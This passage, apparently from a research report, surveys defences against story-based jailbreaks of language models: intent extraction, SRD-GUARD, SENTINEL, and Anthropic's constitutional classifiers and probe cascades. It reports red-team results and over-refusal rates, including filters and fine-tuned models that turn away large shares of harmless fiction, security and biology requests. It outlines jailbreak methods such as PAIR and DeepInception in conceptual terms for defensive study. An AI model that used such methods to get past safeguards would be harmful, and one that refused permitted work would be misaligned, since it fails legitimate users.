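Choosing where to run a detector can help as much as improving it. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), which does similar calculations for deception detectors, points out that checking only high-value decisions raises the share of real attacks among the cases checked. A chatbot developer could similarly score the framing only of prompts that touch on a dangerous subject. If one in 100 of those prompts were attacks, the precision in the example would rise from 0.18% to 15.4%.

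Framing scores are even better suited to red teaming, because testers produce many attacks on purpose. A tester with thousands of generated scenarios could use the scores to find the ones least like ordinary prompts and read those first. A false positive would then waste a few minutes of the tester's time, but it wouldn't turn away anyone with a harmless question.

In live traffic, a prompt with unusual framing needs a second check that examines its goal. A novelist's prompts might score high on framing every day for months, and more framing scores would not show whether any of them contained a harmful request.

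## Recovering the request from the story

One way to check a prompt's goal is to recover the request from the story and judge it alone. Removing the apprentice, the old baker and the swollen dough from the bakery story leaves "Explain why bread rises." A judge that receives only this sentence can't be influenced by the story. It allows the question, but would block it if bread were a forbidden subject.

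Recovering the request should help more against a GUARD prompt, which still contains the original question, than against an AutoRed prompt, which may not contain a direct request.

### Why paraphrasing isn't enough

In 2023, Jain and colleagues had GPT-3.5 paraphrase each prompt before the target model received it. Paraphrasing keeps the meaning but changes the wording, which breaks a GCG string because the string depends on its exact tokens. On Vicuna 7B, attack success fell from 79% to 5%, the same rate as for plain requests. On Alpaca 7B it fell only from 96% to 88%, but Alpaca already answered 95% of the plain requests, so removing the attack string could not make it refuse most of them.

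A story works through its meaning, so it can still work after being paraphrased. A paraphrase of the bakery prompt might be about a trainee in a small-town bread shop, but the scene would still include someone explaining why bread rises. Pratap and colleagues tested a defence that rewrites each prompt seven times and takes a majority vote on the results. Their fluent jailbreaks succeeded 16.00% of the time with this defence and 13.33% without it. The difference is small enough to be chance, so the test shows no benefit but isn't good evidence that the defence makes jailbreaks more successful.

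Paraphrasing also has drawbacks. In the 2023 tests, it lowered the quality of answers to ordinary instructions by about 10% on Vicuna and Alpaca and 15% on Guanaco. GPT-3.5 sometimes answered an instruction instead of paraphrasing it. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) adds that paraphrasing delays the response, because the main model can't start until the paraphrase is ready, whereas a classifier can run at the same time as the main model.

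### Intent-FT: stating the intent before answering

Intent-FT trains the target model to state the intent of an instruction before answering it. In *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs*, Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2025) started with 100 jailbreak prompts, each paired with the plain harmful request behind it. A teacher model received both and wrote a short passage of reasoning that led from the disguised prompt to the plain request, followed by a safe answer. The target model then learned to produce the reasoning and the answer from the disguised prompt alone.

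The training set also included five to ten times as many ordinary instructions, so the model would learn to state the intent of every prompt. These statements don't label a prompt as safe or harmful, because a wrong label could lead to a wrong refusal. For the bakery prompt, the model might write that the user wants a scene that correctly explains why bread rises, and then write the scene.

Yeo and colleagues tested this on 100 harmful requests. GPT-4.1 scored the responses from 1 to 10, and only a 10 counted as a successful attack. The table gives attack success before and after training.

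| Model | PAIR (repeated rewriting) | DeepInception (science fiction) | Template with a machine-made suffix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 88% → 19% | 49% → 0% | 90% → 7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 99% → 22% | 63% → 6% | 99% → 49% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 98% → 40% | 86% → 0% | 63% → 0% |

The fixed science-fiction story almost stopped working, but PAIR, which could try up to 45 prompts per request, remained a serious threat. The strict definition of success, a score of 10, also misses some partial failures. GPT-4.1 mini's average score under PAIR was 6.5 after training, so the requests that didn't reach 10 must have averaged about 4.

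Much of the gain against DeepInception is possible without training. Intention Analysis, an earlier method that prompts a model to identify the intent before responding, reduced DeepInception's success to 0% on all three models. Training helped most against PAIR, which adapts its prompts and still succeeded against Intention Analysis on 32% of requests with Llama, 89% with Qwen and 60% with GPT-4.1 mini.

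The training did little harm to ordinary use in Yeo and colleagues' tests. Scores on three reasoning benchmarks changed by between −4.8 and +1.9 percentage points. Llama and GPT-4.1 mini also refused fewer harmless questions that contain alarming words, such as one about how to "smash" an exam. But those questions don't test how the models treat harmless stories. The ordinary instructions in the training set came from a collection of reasoning problems and had no disguised versions, so the models may have learned to associate elaborate stories with harm.

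Yeo and colleagues also gave untrained models the trained models' intent statements, together with PAIR prompts that had previously succeeded. This stopped nearly all the attacks on GPT-4.1 mini and many on Llama, but helped Qwen much less. The statements evidently contain useful information about the hidden request, but a model given that information can still comply.

### SRD-GUARD: scoring the request with and without the story

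*SRD-GUARD* (Wang, Wan and Wang, 2026) checks a prompt before it reaches the target model and needs no access to the target's internals. One model writes five more direct versions of the prompt. Its instructions are to keep the user's objective, remove unnecessary context, add no new aims and not soften any harmful ones. Four other models then score the original and each rewrite for risk from 0 to 10, and the system averages the four scores for each version.

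If S₀ is the original's score and S₁ to S₅ are the rewrites' scores, the change in risk is:

Δ = (S₁ + S₂ + S₃ + S₄ + S₅)/5 − S₀

The scores determine what happens next:

- If any version scores 6 or more, SRD-GUARD blocks the prompt.
- If every version scores below 3, the original goes through unchanged.
- In all other cases, the target receives a prompt with a safety warning. This is the highest-scoring rewrite if Δ is positive, and the original if it isn't.

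The bakery prompt and its rewrites should all score near 0, so the target would receive the full prompt and write the scene. If a different prompt scores 2 and its rewrites score 4, 4, 4.5, 5 and 5, the rewrites average 4.5 and Δ is 2.5, so the target receives one of the rewrites that scored 5. Wang and colleagues choose the riskiest version because the target is more likely to recognise and refuse a harmful request when it is stated openly.

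The test of SRD-GUARD used 300 AdvBench requests, disguised with three attacks and sent to two target models. On a version of Llama 3 8B that rarely refuses, SRD-GUARD lowered attack success rates by 70 to 89 percentage points, to 1.7% for DeepInception, 9% for the automated attack UniAttack and 15% for CIPHER, which puts requests into code. On DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the attacks had succeeded 14.8% to 52.5% of the time, and SRD-GUARD reduced all three rates to zero.

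Rewriting accounted for much of this. Without it, DeepInception's success rate on the Llama model rose from 1.7% to 53%, while refusals of harmless questions barely changed. This is strong evidence that removing a story can expose harm that the scoring models would otherwise miss. But AdvBench requests are blunt and easy to recognise once the story is gone. A mild AutoRed request might still look harmless after rewriting.

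SRD-GUARD raised the refusal rate on 300 harmless questions about sensitive subjects from 5.7% to 8% on the Llama model and from 10% to 12% on DeepSeek. With Intention Analysis, the rates were 45.7% on Llama and 38.3% on DeepSeek. SRD-GUARD needs more computing power than a single classifier because every prompt requires five rewrites and 24 risk scores.

Rewriting prompts may also cause a problem that refusal rates don't measure. If a novelist's prompt scores between 3 and 6, it may be replaced by a version without the story. The target could then answer with a plain explanation instead of a scene, and the test would not count this as a refusal.

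The results also depend on the choice of scoring models. When Wang and colleagues added a fifth model, the share of CIPHER attacks that SRD-GUARD stopped fell from 85% to 66%, and refusals of harmless questions rose from 8% to 32%. Both figures got worse, whereas a model that was only stricter or more lenient should have improved one and worsened the other. The published setup was the best of those they tried on CIPHER. Because CIPHER is also one of the three attacks in the main results, the setup may do worse on new attacks.

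### SENTINEL: matching the prompt to the answer

SENTINEL, from Chen, Wang and colleagues' *Reactivating Alignment* (2026), uses the beginning of the target's answer to find the parts of the prompt that matter. If the target responds to the bakery prompt by starting to explain yeast and gas, the answer matches the words about dough much better than the description of the village. SENTINEL works while the target is writing and needs access to the target's activations.

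It divides the prompt and the unfinished answer into overlapping windows of 5, 10 and 15 tokens and averages the activations in each window. It then looks for two sets of weights, *p* for the prompt windows and *q* for the answer windows. Each set adds up to 1, and together they should make this expression as small as possible:

pᵀD_xy q − α(pᵀD_xx p + qᵀD_yy q)

The entries of D_xy are squared distances between prompt windows and answer windows, while D_xx and D_yy hold the distances within the prompt and within the answer. The first part favours pairs of windows with similar meanings. The part in brackets rewards spreading the weight over different windows instead of putting it all on the closest pair. Chen and colleagues set α to 0.25.

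Suppose there is one answer window, about yeast, and three prompt windows. The squared distance from the answer is 0.2 for the window about the swollen dough, 0.3 for the baker's explanation and 1.5 for the village. If the dough and the explanation are 0.5 apart and the village is 1.5 from both, the best weights are 0.7 for the dough, 0.3 for the explanation and 0 for the village. With α = 0, the dough would get all the weight.

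SENTINEL turns these weights into a score for every token and removes low-scoring tokens at five different cut-offs. It keeps two of the resulting texts, chosen to differ from each other, and measures the model's activations on them along a refusal direction. If the result is above a threshold set with benign prompts, SENTINEL stops the answer and adds a refusal.

Chen and colleagues used 300 HarmBench test cases per attack. The table shows two of the attacks. One is GPTFuzz, which often creates elaborate role-play. The last two columns give the share of harmless prompts that were refused.

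| Model | GPTFuzz success | PAIR success | Everyday prompts refused | Sensitive but harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32.7% → 1.0% | 26.0% → 2.3% | 0.9% → 3.1% | 15.8% → 34.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 16.3% → 1.7% | 18.3% → 1.7% | 0.8% → 3.1% | 7.4% → 29.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 90.3% → 2.7% | 67.0% → 2.0% | 0.5% → 1.6% | 1.7% → 24.7% |
| Vicuna 7B | 39.7% → 4.3% | 67.3% → 7.3% | 0.5% → 2.1% | 5.3% → 20.8% |

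The protection is strong, but the model now refuses between a fifth and a third of the harmless prompts on sensitive topics. Most rival defences in the same tests refused even more. Scores on general knowledge, reasoning and mathematics fell by up to 3 points. Checks averaged less than half a second, even for prompts of about 1,500 tokens.

These tests checked the answer every ten tokens, at most ten times. The first 100 tokens of a scene can easily describe only the shop and the weather, so a deployed version would need to keep checking after that.

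### When the context is evidence

The main objection to separating a request from its story is that context sometimes determines whether the request is legitimate. Suppose a plumber asks when a bakery is empty and explains that the pipes need replacing, while a burglar asks the same thing and explains that the till is full. Without the context, both requests become "When is the bakery empty?" A judge that sees only this question might refuse the plumber or help the burglar, because it no longer has the plumber's innocent reason or the burglar's admission.

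*OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) presents a test built around this problem, with 115 tasks that each have a benign, an ambiguous and a malicious version. A defence that reduced all three versions to the same request would have to judge them alike and would be wrong about at least one.

But models don't necessarily use the context well when they have it. Uppaal and colleagues gave 20 models the full prompts and scored their answers for helpfulness from 0 to 1, with any unsafe answer getting 0. The average was 0.42, and the best model, GPT-5.4, scored 0.56. Part of the shortfall is unavoidable, because a model can often do little to help safely with a malicious request.

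A stated reason is also easier to trust when it counts against the user, because someone with an innocent purpose has no reason to claim a harmful one. Under OpenAI's policy, as Yuan and colleagues describe it, if a user clearly states an intention to cause harm, the model should refuse even general information that it could otherwise give. A defence could likewise keep any admissions while giving little weight to excuses, which a user with a harmful purpose has every reason to invent.

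None of the three defences simply discards the context. An Intent-FT model still has the whole prompt when it answers. Wang and colleagues accept that wording alone can't separate a real purpose from a disguise, so they instruct SRD-GUARD's rewriting model to keep essential context, and the system also scores the original prompt. They acknowledge that no setting can eliminate both missed attacks and wrong refusals.

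SENTINEL evaluates only the extracted text and had the largest increase in refusals, but the loss of context may not be the cause. When Chen and colleagues scored the full text on Llama 2 7B without extracting anything, that version refused more harmless prompts than SENTINEL did. The three defences also used different models and different sets of harmless questions, so their refusal rates don't show which one handles context best. None of those sets was a collection of ordinary fiction.

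*FalseReject* (2025) instead trains models to distinguish the safe readings of an ambiguous question from the unsafe ones and to help only with the safe ones. For the bakery question, a model could explain how to arrange repairs with the owner, which would help the plumber but be of little use to the burglar.

### When the extractor is misled

A model that extracts the intent must first read the jailbreak, so the jailbreak can mislead it too. *DoubtProbe* (2026) makes this criticism of defences that ask a model to judge a prompt's meaning, because they rely on the same interpretation that the attack tries to manipulate.

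The extractor can misunderstand the request. In an example from *A Causal Perspective for Enhancing Jailbreak Attack and Defense* (2026), a prompt asks a model to repeat a book's claim that abolishing borders would unite the world. A plain extractor identified the intent as uniting the world by abolishing borders, which confuses the book's claim with the user's request. An extractor with more guidance correctly identified the request to repeat the claim.

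The extractor can also produce the forbidden content. When Chen and colleagues tested Intention Analysis, one role-play prompt led the model to write the harmful text inside its statement of intent, before refusing in the next step. An application could hide the statement from the user, but the example shows that asking for an analysis doesn't stop a model from following the prompt.

Intent-FT is exposed to this problem because the same model states the intent and writes the answer. When an attack still succeeded, the model may have misstated the intent, or it may have stated it correctly and complied anyway. The published success rates don't distinguish between these two cases.

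SRD-GUARD uses a separate model for rewriting, and a single rewrite that scores 6 is enough to block a prompt. But all five rewrites come from the same model, so a story that misleads it in one rewrite could mislead it in all of them. Wang and colleagues did not test attacks on the rewriting model. Jain and colleagues, who had full access to a paraphraser's internals, found an input that made it return a ten-token attack string unchanged. This would be harder without that access.

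SENTINEL compares activations rather than asking a model to interpret the prompt, so instructions in the prompt can't make it ignore something, although role-play can still make the matching less accurate. Chen and colleagues measured the probability that a token from the original request scores higher than a token from the surrounding text, where 0.5 is chance. The probability was close to 1 for GCG. For GPTFuzz it was about 0.9 on Llama 2 and 0.75 on Vicuna, because the models, especially Vicuna, often wrote about the role instead of answering the request. Such errors are less dangerous, since an answer that ignores the request doesn't give the attacker what they wanted.

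Chen and colleagues then simulated an attacker with full access to Vicuna and SENTINEL who tried to give the request's tokens low scores. When the answer only had to begin in a compliant tone, the measure fell to between 0.14 and 0.32, but the answers often drifted off topic or became gibberish. When the answer also had to contain the forbidden content, the measure rose to at least 0.95. At most 6.7% of the attacks succeeded in either case. The simulated attacker adjusted numerical inputs instead of writing stories, so the result may not fully apply to scenario jailbreaks. But any attacker faces the same difficulty, because an answer that fulfils the request will usually resemble it.

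## Filtering the conversation and the answer

A filter on the answer only has to recognise forbidden content, so it can ignore the story around it. If explaining breadmaking were forbidden, the filter would block any explanation of why dough rises, without having to determine whether the user is a novelist. It would correctly allow a scene that contained only flour and early-morning gossip.

Filtering answers works best when the content is dangerous whoever asks for it. Working instructions for a chemical weapon are as useful in a character's speech as in a numbered list. The harm done by the rhetorical tricks in Kanke's test, however, depends on their purpose, which the text alone may not show. The best-documented filters on answers first targeted weapons content.

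### Separate filters for the prompt and the answer

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first version of *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) in January 2025. The method starts from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and restricted kinds of content. For chemical weapons, the list permits explaining high-school chemistry but not purifying restricted chemicals. A language model uses the list to generate training examples for two classifiers.

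The input classifier checks the prompt before the target model answers. The output classifier receives only the answer. At every token, it estimates whether the complete answer will be harmful, and the system stops the answer if the estimate passes a threshold. The user can therefore read the answer as the model writes it, which avoids most of the delay of checking a finished response, but the system can't take back text already on the screen.

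Sharma and colleagues first tested a prototype by inviting 405 people to break it, for rewards of up to $15,000. They looked for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on nearly all questions in a field. The researchers cared most about these because someone without training would need reliable answers to many separate questions to build a weapon. In an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours, no participant got answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model's answers, although some harmful information did get out. One report looked like a universal jailbreak, but it came from a programming error that let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier raised a flag.

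The prototype refused far too many harmless requests to be suitable for everyday use. A later version, built on a smaller model and trained only on chemical weapons, refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts unseen in training, compared with 14% without the classifiers. It raised refusals on real Claude traffic by 0.38 percentage points and increased computation by 23.7%. Anthropic's own summary also mentions one universal jailbreak found through a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to report faults.

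### Reading the answer together with the prompt

A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) reported in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that attackers could defeat filters that checked only one side of a conversation by spreading harmful content across harmless-looking parts. These attacks also made the target model less capable. Two of them lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, from 74.2% to 32.3% and 49%. Because one attack reduced accuracy less than the other, the researchers worried that other attacks might reduce it even less.

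Cunningham and colleagues use an exchange classifier, which checks the answer together with the prompt. The answer "Around four, once the last tray is out" could help a customer who wants warm rolls or a burglar who wants to know when the bakery is empty. A filter that sees only the answer can't distinguish these cases. The exchange classifier first checks the prompt alone, then checks the answer in batches of tokens as the model writes it, with the prompt still in view. The researchers found that their existing input classifier could do this without special training.

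The exchange classifier processes the whole story around a request, so the story could in principle mislead it. An output-only filter avoids this risk because it receives only the answer. But the exchange classifier also processes the answer, so the story would have to make the dangerous content itself look acceptable. In red teaming, testers found serious jailbreaks about half as often per query with the exchange classifier as with the separate filters. The computation required rose by 50% because a larger model now checked the answers.

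### A probe for everything, a classifier for the rest

Most conversations have nothing to do with weapons, so running a large classifier on all of them wastes computing power. Cunningham and colleagues therefore built a cascade, in which a lightweight first stage screens everything and a stronger second stage examines only what the first stage flags. Because the first stage's flags lead to a second check instead of a refusal, its threshold can be low enough to catch nearly all attacks.

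In the first cascade, both stages were language models, the first about a third the size of the second. Around 10% of traffic reached the second stage. Together with newer models and more efficient software, this reduced computation by a factor of 5.4 compared with the single exchange classifier. But the first stage still processed every conversation, and it accounted for about 77% of the remaining computation.

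The final version replaces the first stage with a linear probe, a small calculation on activations that the target model has already computed. At each token *t*, the probe joins the activations from all the model's layers into one long list, ψ_t. It multiplies each entry by a learned weight, adds up the results and adds a constant *b*:

z_t = Wᵀψ_t + b

probability of harm = σ(z_t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z_t))

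Scores of −2, 0 and 2 correspond to probabilities of 0.12, 0.5 and 0.88. For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer, the probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with four billion parameters needs about eight billion operations per token, roughly 20,000 times as many.

A single odd word can produce a high score, so during training the probe averages its scores over the last *M* tokens, with *M* set to 16:

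z̄_t = (z_t + z_(t−1) + … + z_(t−M+1)) / M

Suppose fifteen tokens score −2 and one scores 8. Without averaging, the one high score would give a probability of harm above 0.999, but the average score of −1.375 gives about 0.20. If all sixteen tokens score 1.5, the probability is 0.82, so steady evidence counts for more than a single spike. In use, the system keeps a running average that favours recent tokens, because this requires storing only one number.

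Training the probe raises a problem that matters especially for stories. The label applies to the whole conversation, but a harmful scene may open with a hundred harmless tokens about the weather. If the training data contained that opening twice, once before a harmful passage and once before a harmless one, ordinary training would push the probe towards a probability of 0.5 throughout the opening. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by giving each position a weight in the training loss:

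w_t = exp(z̄_t/τ) / Σ exp(z̄_s/τ)

The sum runs over all positions *s* in the conversation, and τ, here 1, controls how strongly the weights favour high scores. In a conversation with just two positions, a description of the shop scoring −3 and a dangerous explanation scoring 2, the description gets less than 1% of the weight, so the probe can keep scoring it as harmless. The same rule heavily penalizes a confident false alarm in a harmless conversation, which is useful because one alarm is enough to stop an answer.

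On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red teaming, the probe missed fewer attacks than the smaller of the two separate classifiers and only slightly more than the larger one. The averaging, the weighting and the use of every layer all helped. However, the probe flagged harmless scientific questions more often than the classifiers, which is a reason not to refuse requests based on the probe alone.

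When the probe's score passes a threshold, a classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and fast model, examines the exchange. The system then combines the two scores:

z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

Suppose the system refuses whenever the result is above 0, and the probe scores a novelist's scene at 2. If the classifier gives the scene −3, the result is 1.10 − 1.35 = −0.25, and the scene goes through. If the classifier gives it a less confident −1, the result is 1.10 − 0.45 = 0.65, and the system refuses. Combining the scores helps because the probe and the classifier make fairly different mistakes. When suspicious exchanges were ranked, the two classifiers agreed with each other more than the probe agreed with the larger classifier.

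Cunningham and colleagues ran this system in the background on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 throughout December 2025. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% for refusal. The paper defines the 0.05% as a share of all queries, although Anthropic's summary calls it a refusal rate on harmless queries. Real attacks are so rare that most of the flagged queries could still be harmless, but the rate of wrong refusals can't be much higher than 0.05%.

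The cascade also accounts for less of the fall in the refusal rate from 0.38% to 0.05% than it seems. When Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the older design with separate filters, it refused only 0.073% of real traffic. The single exchange classifier refused 0.038% and the first cascade 0.036%, both less than the final system. The final system's clear advantage is that it needs only 3.5% of the extra computing power the separate filters need, which adds roughly 1% to the computing power used to run the model.

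### What a handful of jailbreaks can show

Cunningham and colleagues had people attack all four systems with eight questions about weapons. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The range in the table is a 95% confidence interval for the rate underlying each count, assuming every query was an independent try.

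| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Per 100,000 queries | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters | 13 | 695,000 | 1.9 | 1.0 to 3.2 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.9 | 0.1 to 3.2 |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 5 | 569,000 | 0.9 | 0.3 to 2.1 |
| Cascade with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.5 | 0.01 to 2.8 |

The ranges overlap so much that the counts can't rank the three newer systems. Even the gap between the separate filters and the cascade with the probe is uncertain. If the two were equally hard to break, chance would produce a split at least this favourable to the newer one about 15% of the time. The evidence is stronger for the three newer systems combined, which had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries. Chance would produce a gap that large less than 5% of the time.

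Even that calculation is generous, because the queries aren't independent. One tester may send thousands of variants of a single idea. The test conditions also changed. For the two cascades, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top reward to $35,000 and paid less for attacks that worked on only some questions. The guarded model also changed, from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4 and then to Sonnet 4.5. Cunningham and colleagues argue that the classifiers matter much more than the model behind them, but they did not test all four systems on the same model.

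The low rates are still informative, because hundreds of thousands of queries from people with a financial motive produced very few serious breaks. The only serious break against the final system took 30 hours to find, and nobody found a universal jailbreak for that system in an estimated 1,736 hours of work.

A universal jailbreak may exist even if a bounty doesn't produce one. The bounty for the first cascade didn't produce one either, but experts outside the programme found some with considerable effort and automated tools. To be 95% confident that serious jailbreaks occur less than once in a million queries, a company would need about three million independent queries without one.

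These four systems cover only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Most of the questions that GUARD derives from official guidelines concern other topics, so the answers fall outside what these classifiers are designed to block, however low their error rates.

### Filters for cyberattacks and biology

Anthropic has since extended the approach to cyberattacks. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, uses the same two stages, a probe on activations followed by a classifier. A flagged request usually goes to a weaker model instead of being refused. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 0.05%, because a session can contain many queries. Anthropic acknowledged that it had set the filters strictly enough to catch some harmless requests.

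SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public* reports the launch test results. In a public bounty, about 100,000 attempts produced no universal jailbreak and two that worked only on particular, simpler tasks. An automated attacker had up to 400 turns and could go back and try again whenever the filter blocked it. It succeeded on 5.4% of tasks, most of them simple, compared with 56.6% when the target was Claude Opus 4.8.

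The UK government's AI Security Institute got further. Within a few hours it developed a jailbreak that worked for single requests about finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two days it had extended the method to several consecutive steps, but not to a complete attack. The institute warned that it could not compare Fable's safeguards with others because its testing time was too short and its methods were too new for this setting. Still, its partial success shows that results depend heavily on who does the testing.

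Legitimate users noticed the filters immediately. An IBM security researcher complained that Fable refused even to read a blog post if the subject was close to cybersecurity, and another specialist found that a request to "write secure code" set off the safeguards.

These errors were partly deliberate. The filter blocks some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through, which Anthropic calls a "safety margin". Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. In a fuller account of the cyber filters, it sorts requests into four groups. The filters should block prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, and high-risk work that security professionals do every day, such as breaking into a client's system with permission. They also block a large fraction of low-risk requests as part of the margin, but should allow plainly benign work,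 such as fixing known bugs.

For high-risk work, checking the answer can't show whether a request is legitimate, because what separates a hired tester from a criminal is authorisation. Anthropic therefore checks the user outside the conversation. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable has the strong filters and is open to everyone, while organisations in security or biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos. Approved organisations then don't need to justify their requests with a convincing story in the prompt.

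The biology filters show how much the position of the boundary matters. Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked, because Anthropic judged that waiting for a precise filter would have delayed the model by weeks or months. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that a rewritten constitution and newly trained classifier cut the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model by about 85%. Questions about symptoms and laboratory results now mostly go through, but those about virology, toxicology and molecular design still don't. Anthropic checked that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" on harmful content, but that statement is too vague to show how many more attacks the new boundary lets in.

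OpenAI also uses two stages. As Cunningham and colleagues describe it, a fast classifier first checks whether a conversation concerns a high-risk field such as biology, and if it does, a second classifier that uses more compute examines it. Anthropic's probe instead checks for signs of harm or a jailbreak from the start. Topics are easier to detect, and a fictional setting does little to hide them, since a bakery scene about yeast is still about yeast. But a topic filter also sends every biology student's homework to the second stage, so that stage must be accurate and use little enough compute to handle the load.

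### When the release waits for the filter

When a model depends on a filter to be fit for public use, a way past the filter can take the model off the market. This happened to Fable 5 in its first month. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that a jailbreak technique prompted the US government to impose export controls, and that the model returned on 1 July with a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. That figure applies to one known technique and is weak evidence about new ones.

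The episode also raised the question of how serious a jailbreak must be before a company or government should act. Anthropic has drafted a severity scale from 0 to 4 for cyber jailbreaks, based on how far the technique takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how much effort it takes to use and how easily others could find it. The first factor alone can decide the score. In Anthropic's example, a jailbreak that revealed the Log4Shell software flaw would have been serious in December 2021, before anyone else knew of it. The same jailbreak would score 0 today because every scanner detects the flaw, although an attack success rate would count both cases equally.

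In November 2026, Anthropic was holding back the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei's description of the classifiers as "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. The pause had already delayed some launches. Anthropic had also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring.

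The passage doesn't say what the standard is. There is a good argument for raising it as models become more capable, because a filter doesn't remove a model's abilities. A jailbreak that succeeds once in 200,000 tries does more damage if the model behind the filter can outperform experts. Etay Maor of the security company Cato Networks told SC Media that such protections are more like speed bumps than barricades, and that attackers with enough time and money will keep testing until they find a way through.

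For that reason, Anthropic doesn't rely on the classifiers alone. An earlier Anthropic account describes contractors who watch public forums and black markets for signs of new jailbreaks, and a set of rapid responses for when one appears. These measures, like the filters, work only while the model runs on computers the developer controls. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without the filter.

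A pause also binds only the company that declares it. Around the launch of Fable 5 in June, Anthropic predicted that other companies could release models of the same class with fewer protections within six to twelve months. That period began in December 2026.

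## Training on generated scenarios without blocking ordinary fiction

A scenario generator built for testing can also supply training data for safeguards. Any story that gets a forbidden answer from a model is an example of what a filter should catch, and the generator can write thousands of them. But a harmless scene set in a bakery can have the same form as a scenario jailbreak. If every story in the training data hides something harmful, a filter can learn to treat any story as harmful.

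Suppose the data contains 1,000 harmful requests inside stories and 1,000 harmless requests without stories. A filter that flags every story and nothing else gets all 2,000 right, so training doesn't push it to use the content of the request. If the developers add 1,000 harmless requests inside stories, the same rule gets a third of the 3,000 prompts wrong, and the filter can improve only by using the request inside each story.

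### Granite Guardian's harmless prompts

*Granite Guardian* (Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues, December 2024) describes an early open example of this kind of training. IBM trained two filters, with two and eight billion parameters, on human-labelled conversations and synthetic prompts. Two Mixtral models wrote plain harmful requests from a list of risks, then rewrote them using one or three of 24 disguises, with instructions to keep asking for the same information. The same models also wrote harmless requests that merely sound alarming, such as how to smash a ball in tennis.

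The harmless requests follow ten categories from XSTest, a public test of exaggerated caution. These include words with two meanings, figurative language and historical events, but the only category about fiction concerns the privacy of fictional characters. Padhi and colleagues don't describe putting any harmless requests into the 24 disguises. A filter could therefore learn from their data that the word "smash" is often harmless, but it would find much less evidence that role-play is often harmless too.

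On a combined set of public benchmarks, the larger Granite Guardian filter caught 73.5% of harmful items, and 78.1% of its flags were correct. Llama Guard 2, the strongest competitor by F1 score, caught 62.7%, with 85.2% of its flags correct. Granite Guardian found more harm but also raised more false alarms. With the threshold set to flag about 10% of harmless items, it caught 68% of harmful ones. None of these figures covers fiction separately.

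*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) found a different problem in a later version, Granite Guardian 3.2, which answered the prompt instead of classifying it in 11.1% of its responses. This can happen when a filter is built from a chat model.

### Training on harmful role-play alone

*Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (Gupta, Shah and Zhang, 2026) gives the clearest measurement of what the harmless half of the training data contributes, using chat models trained to refuse. The researchers took 5,000 harmful prompts from WildJailbreak, a public collection made up mostly of long role-play prompts, and sampled 64 answers to each prompt from both Llama 3 8B and the smaller Llama 3.2 3B. For each model, they pooled the prompts that succeeded on some tries but not all, and paired each with one of the model's own safe answers.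 They then trained each model on the half of its pool that had succeeded most often, about 1,200 prompts.

A second version alternated these prompts with an equal number of harmless ones that look like jailbreaks, each paired with a helpful answer. The table shows results on WildJailbreak's test prompts, except for the last column, which uses plain harmless prompts from another collection.

| Model | Training prompts | Attack success | Harmless jailbreak-like prompts refused | Plain harmless prompts refused |
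|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | No extra training | 11.5% | 22.4% | 4.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | Harmful only | 2.1% | 83.8% | 32.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | Harmful and harmless | 5.1% | 49.0% | 14.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | No extra training | 20.1% | 14.3% | 5.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Harmful only | 1.1% | 90.0% | 55.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Harmful and harmless | 3.4% | 66.2% | 19.0% |

Training on harmful prompts alone stopped most attacks, but the models then refused nearly all prompts that looked like jailbreaks, including harmless ones. Novelists, people playing text games and teachers who ask a model to act as a historical figure all write such prompts. Fine-tuning in general doesn't explain the increase in refusals, because when Gupta and colleagues trained the models on the same number of plain harmless prompts, refusals of harmless jailbreak-like prompts rose by at most 10 percentage points.

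Adding harmless role-play to the training data only partly reversed the increase in refusals. The 8B model still refused 49.0% of the harmless jailbreak-like prompts, more than twice its original rate. Training on the same harmless prompts with a random half of the harmful pool lowered refusals to 30.0%, with an attack success rate of 7.9%.

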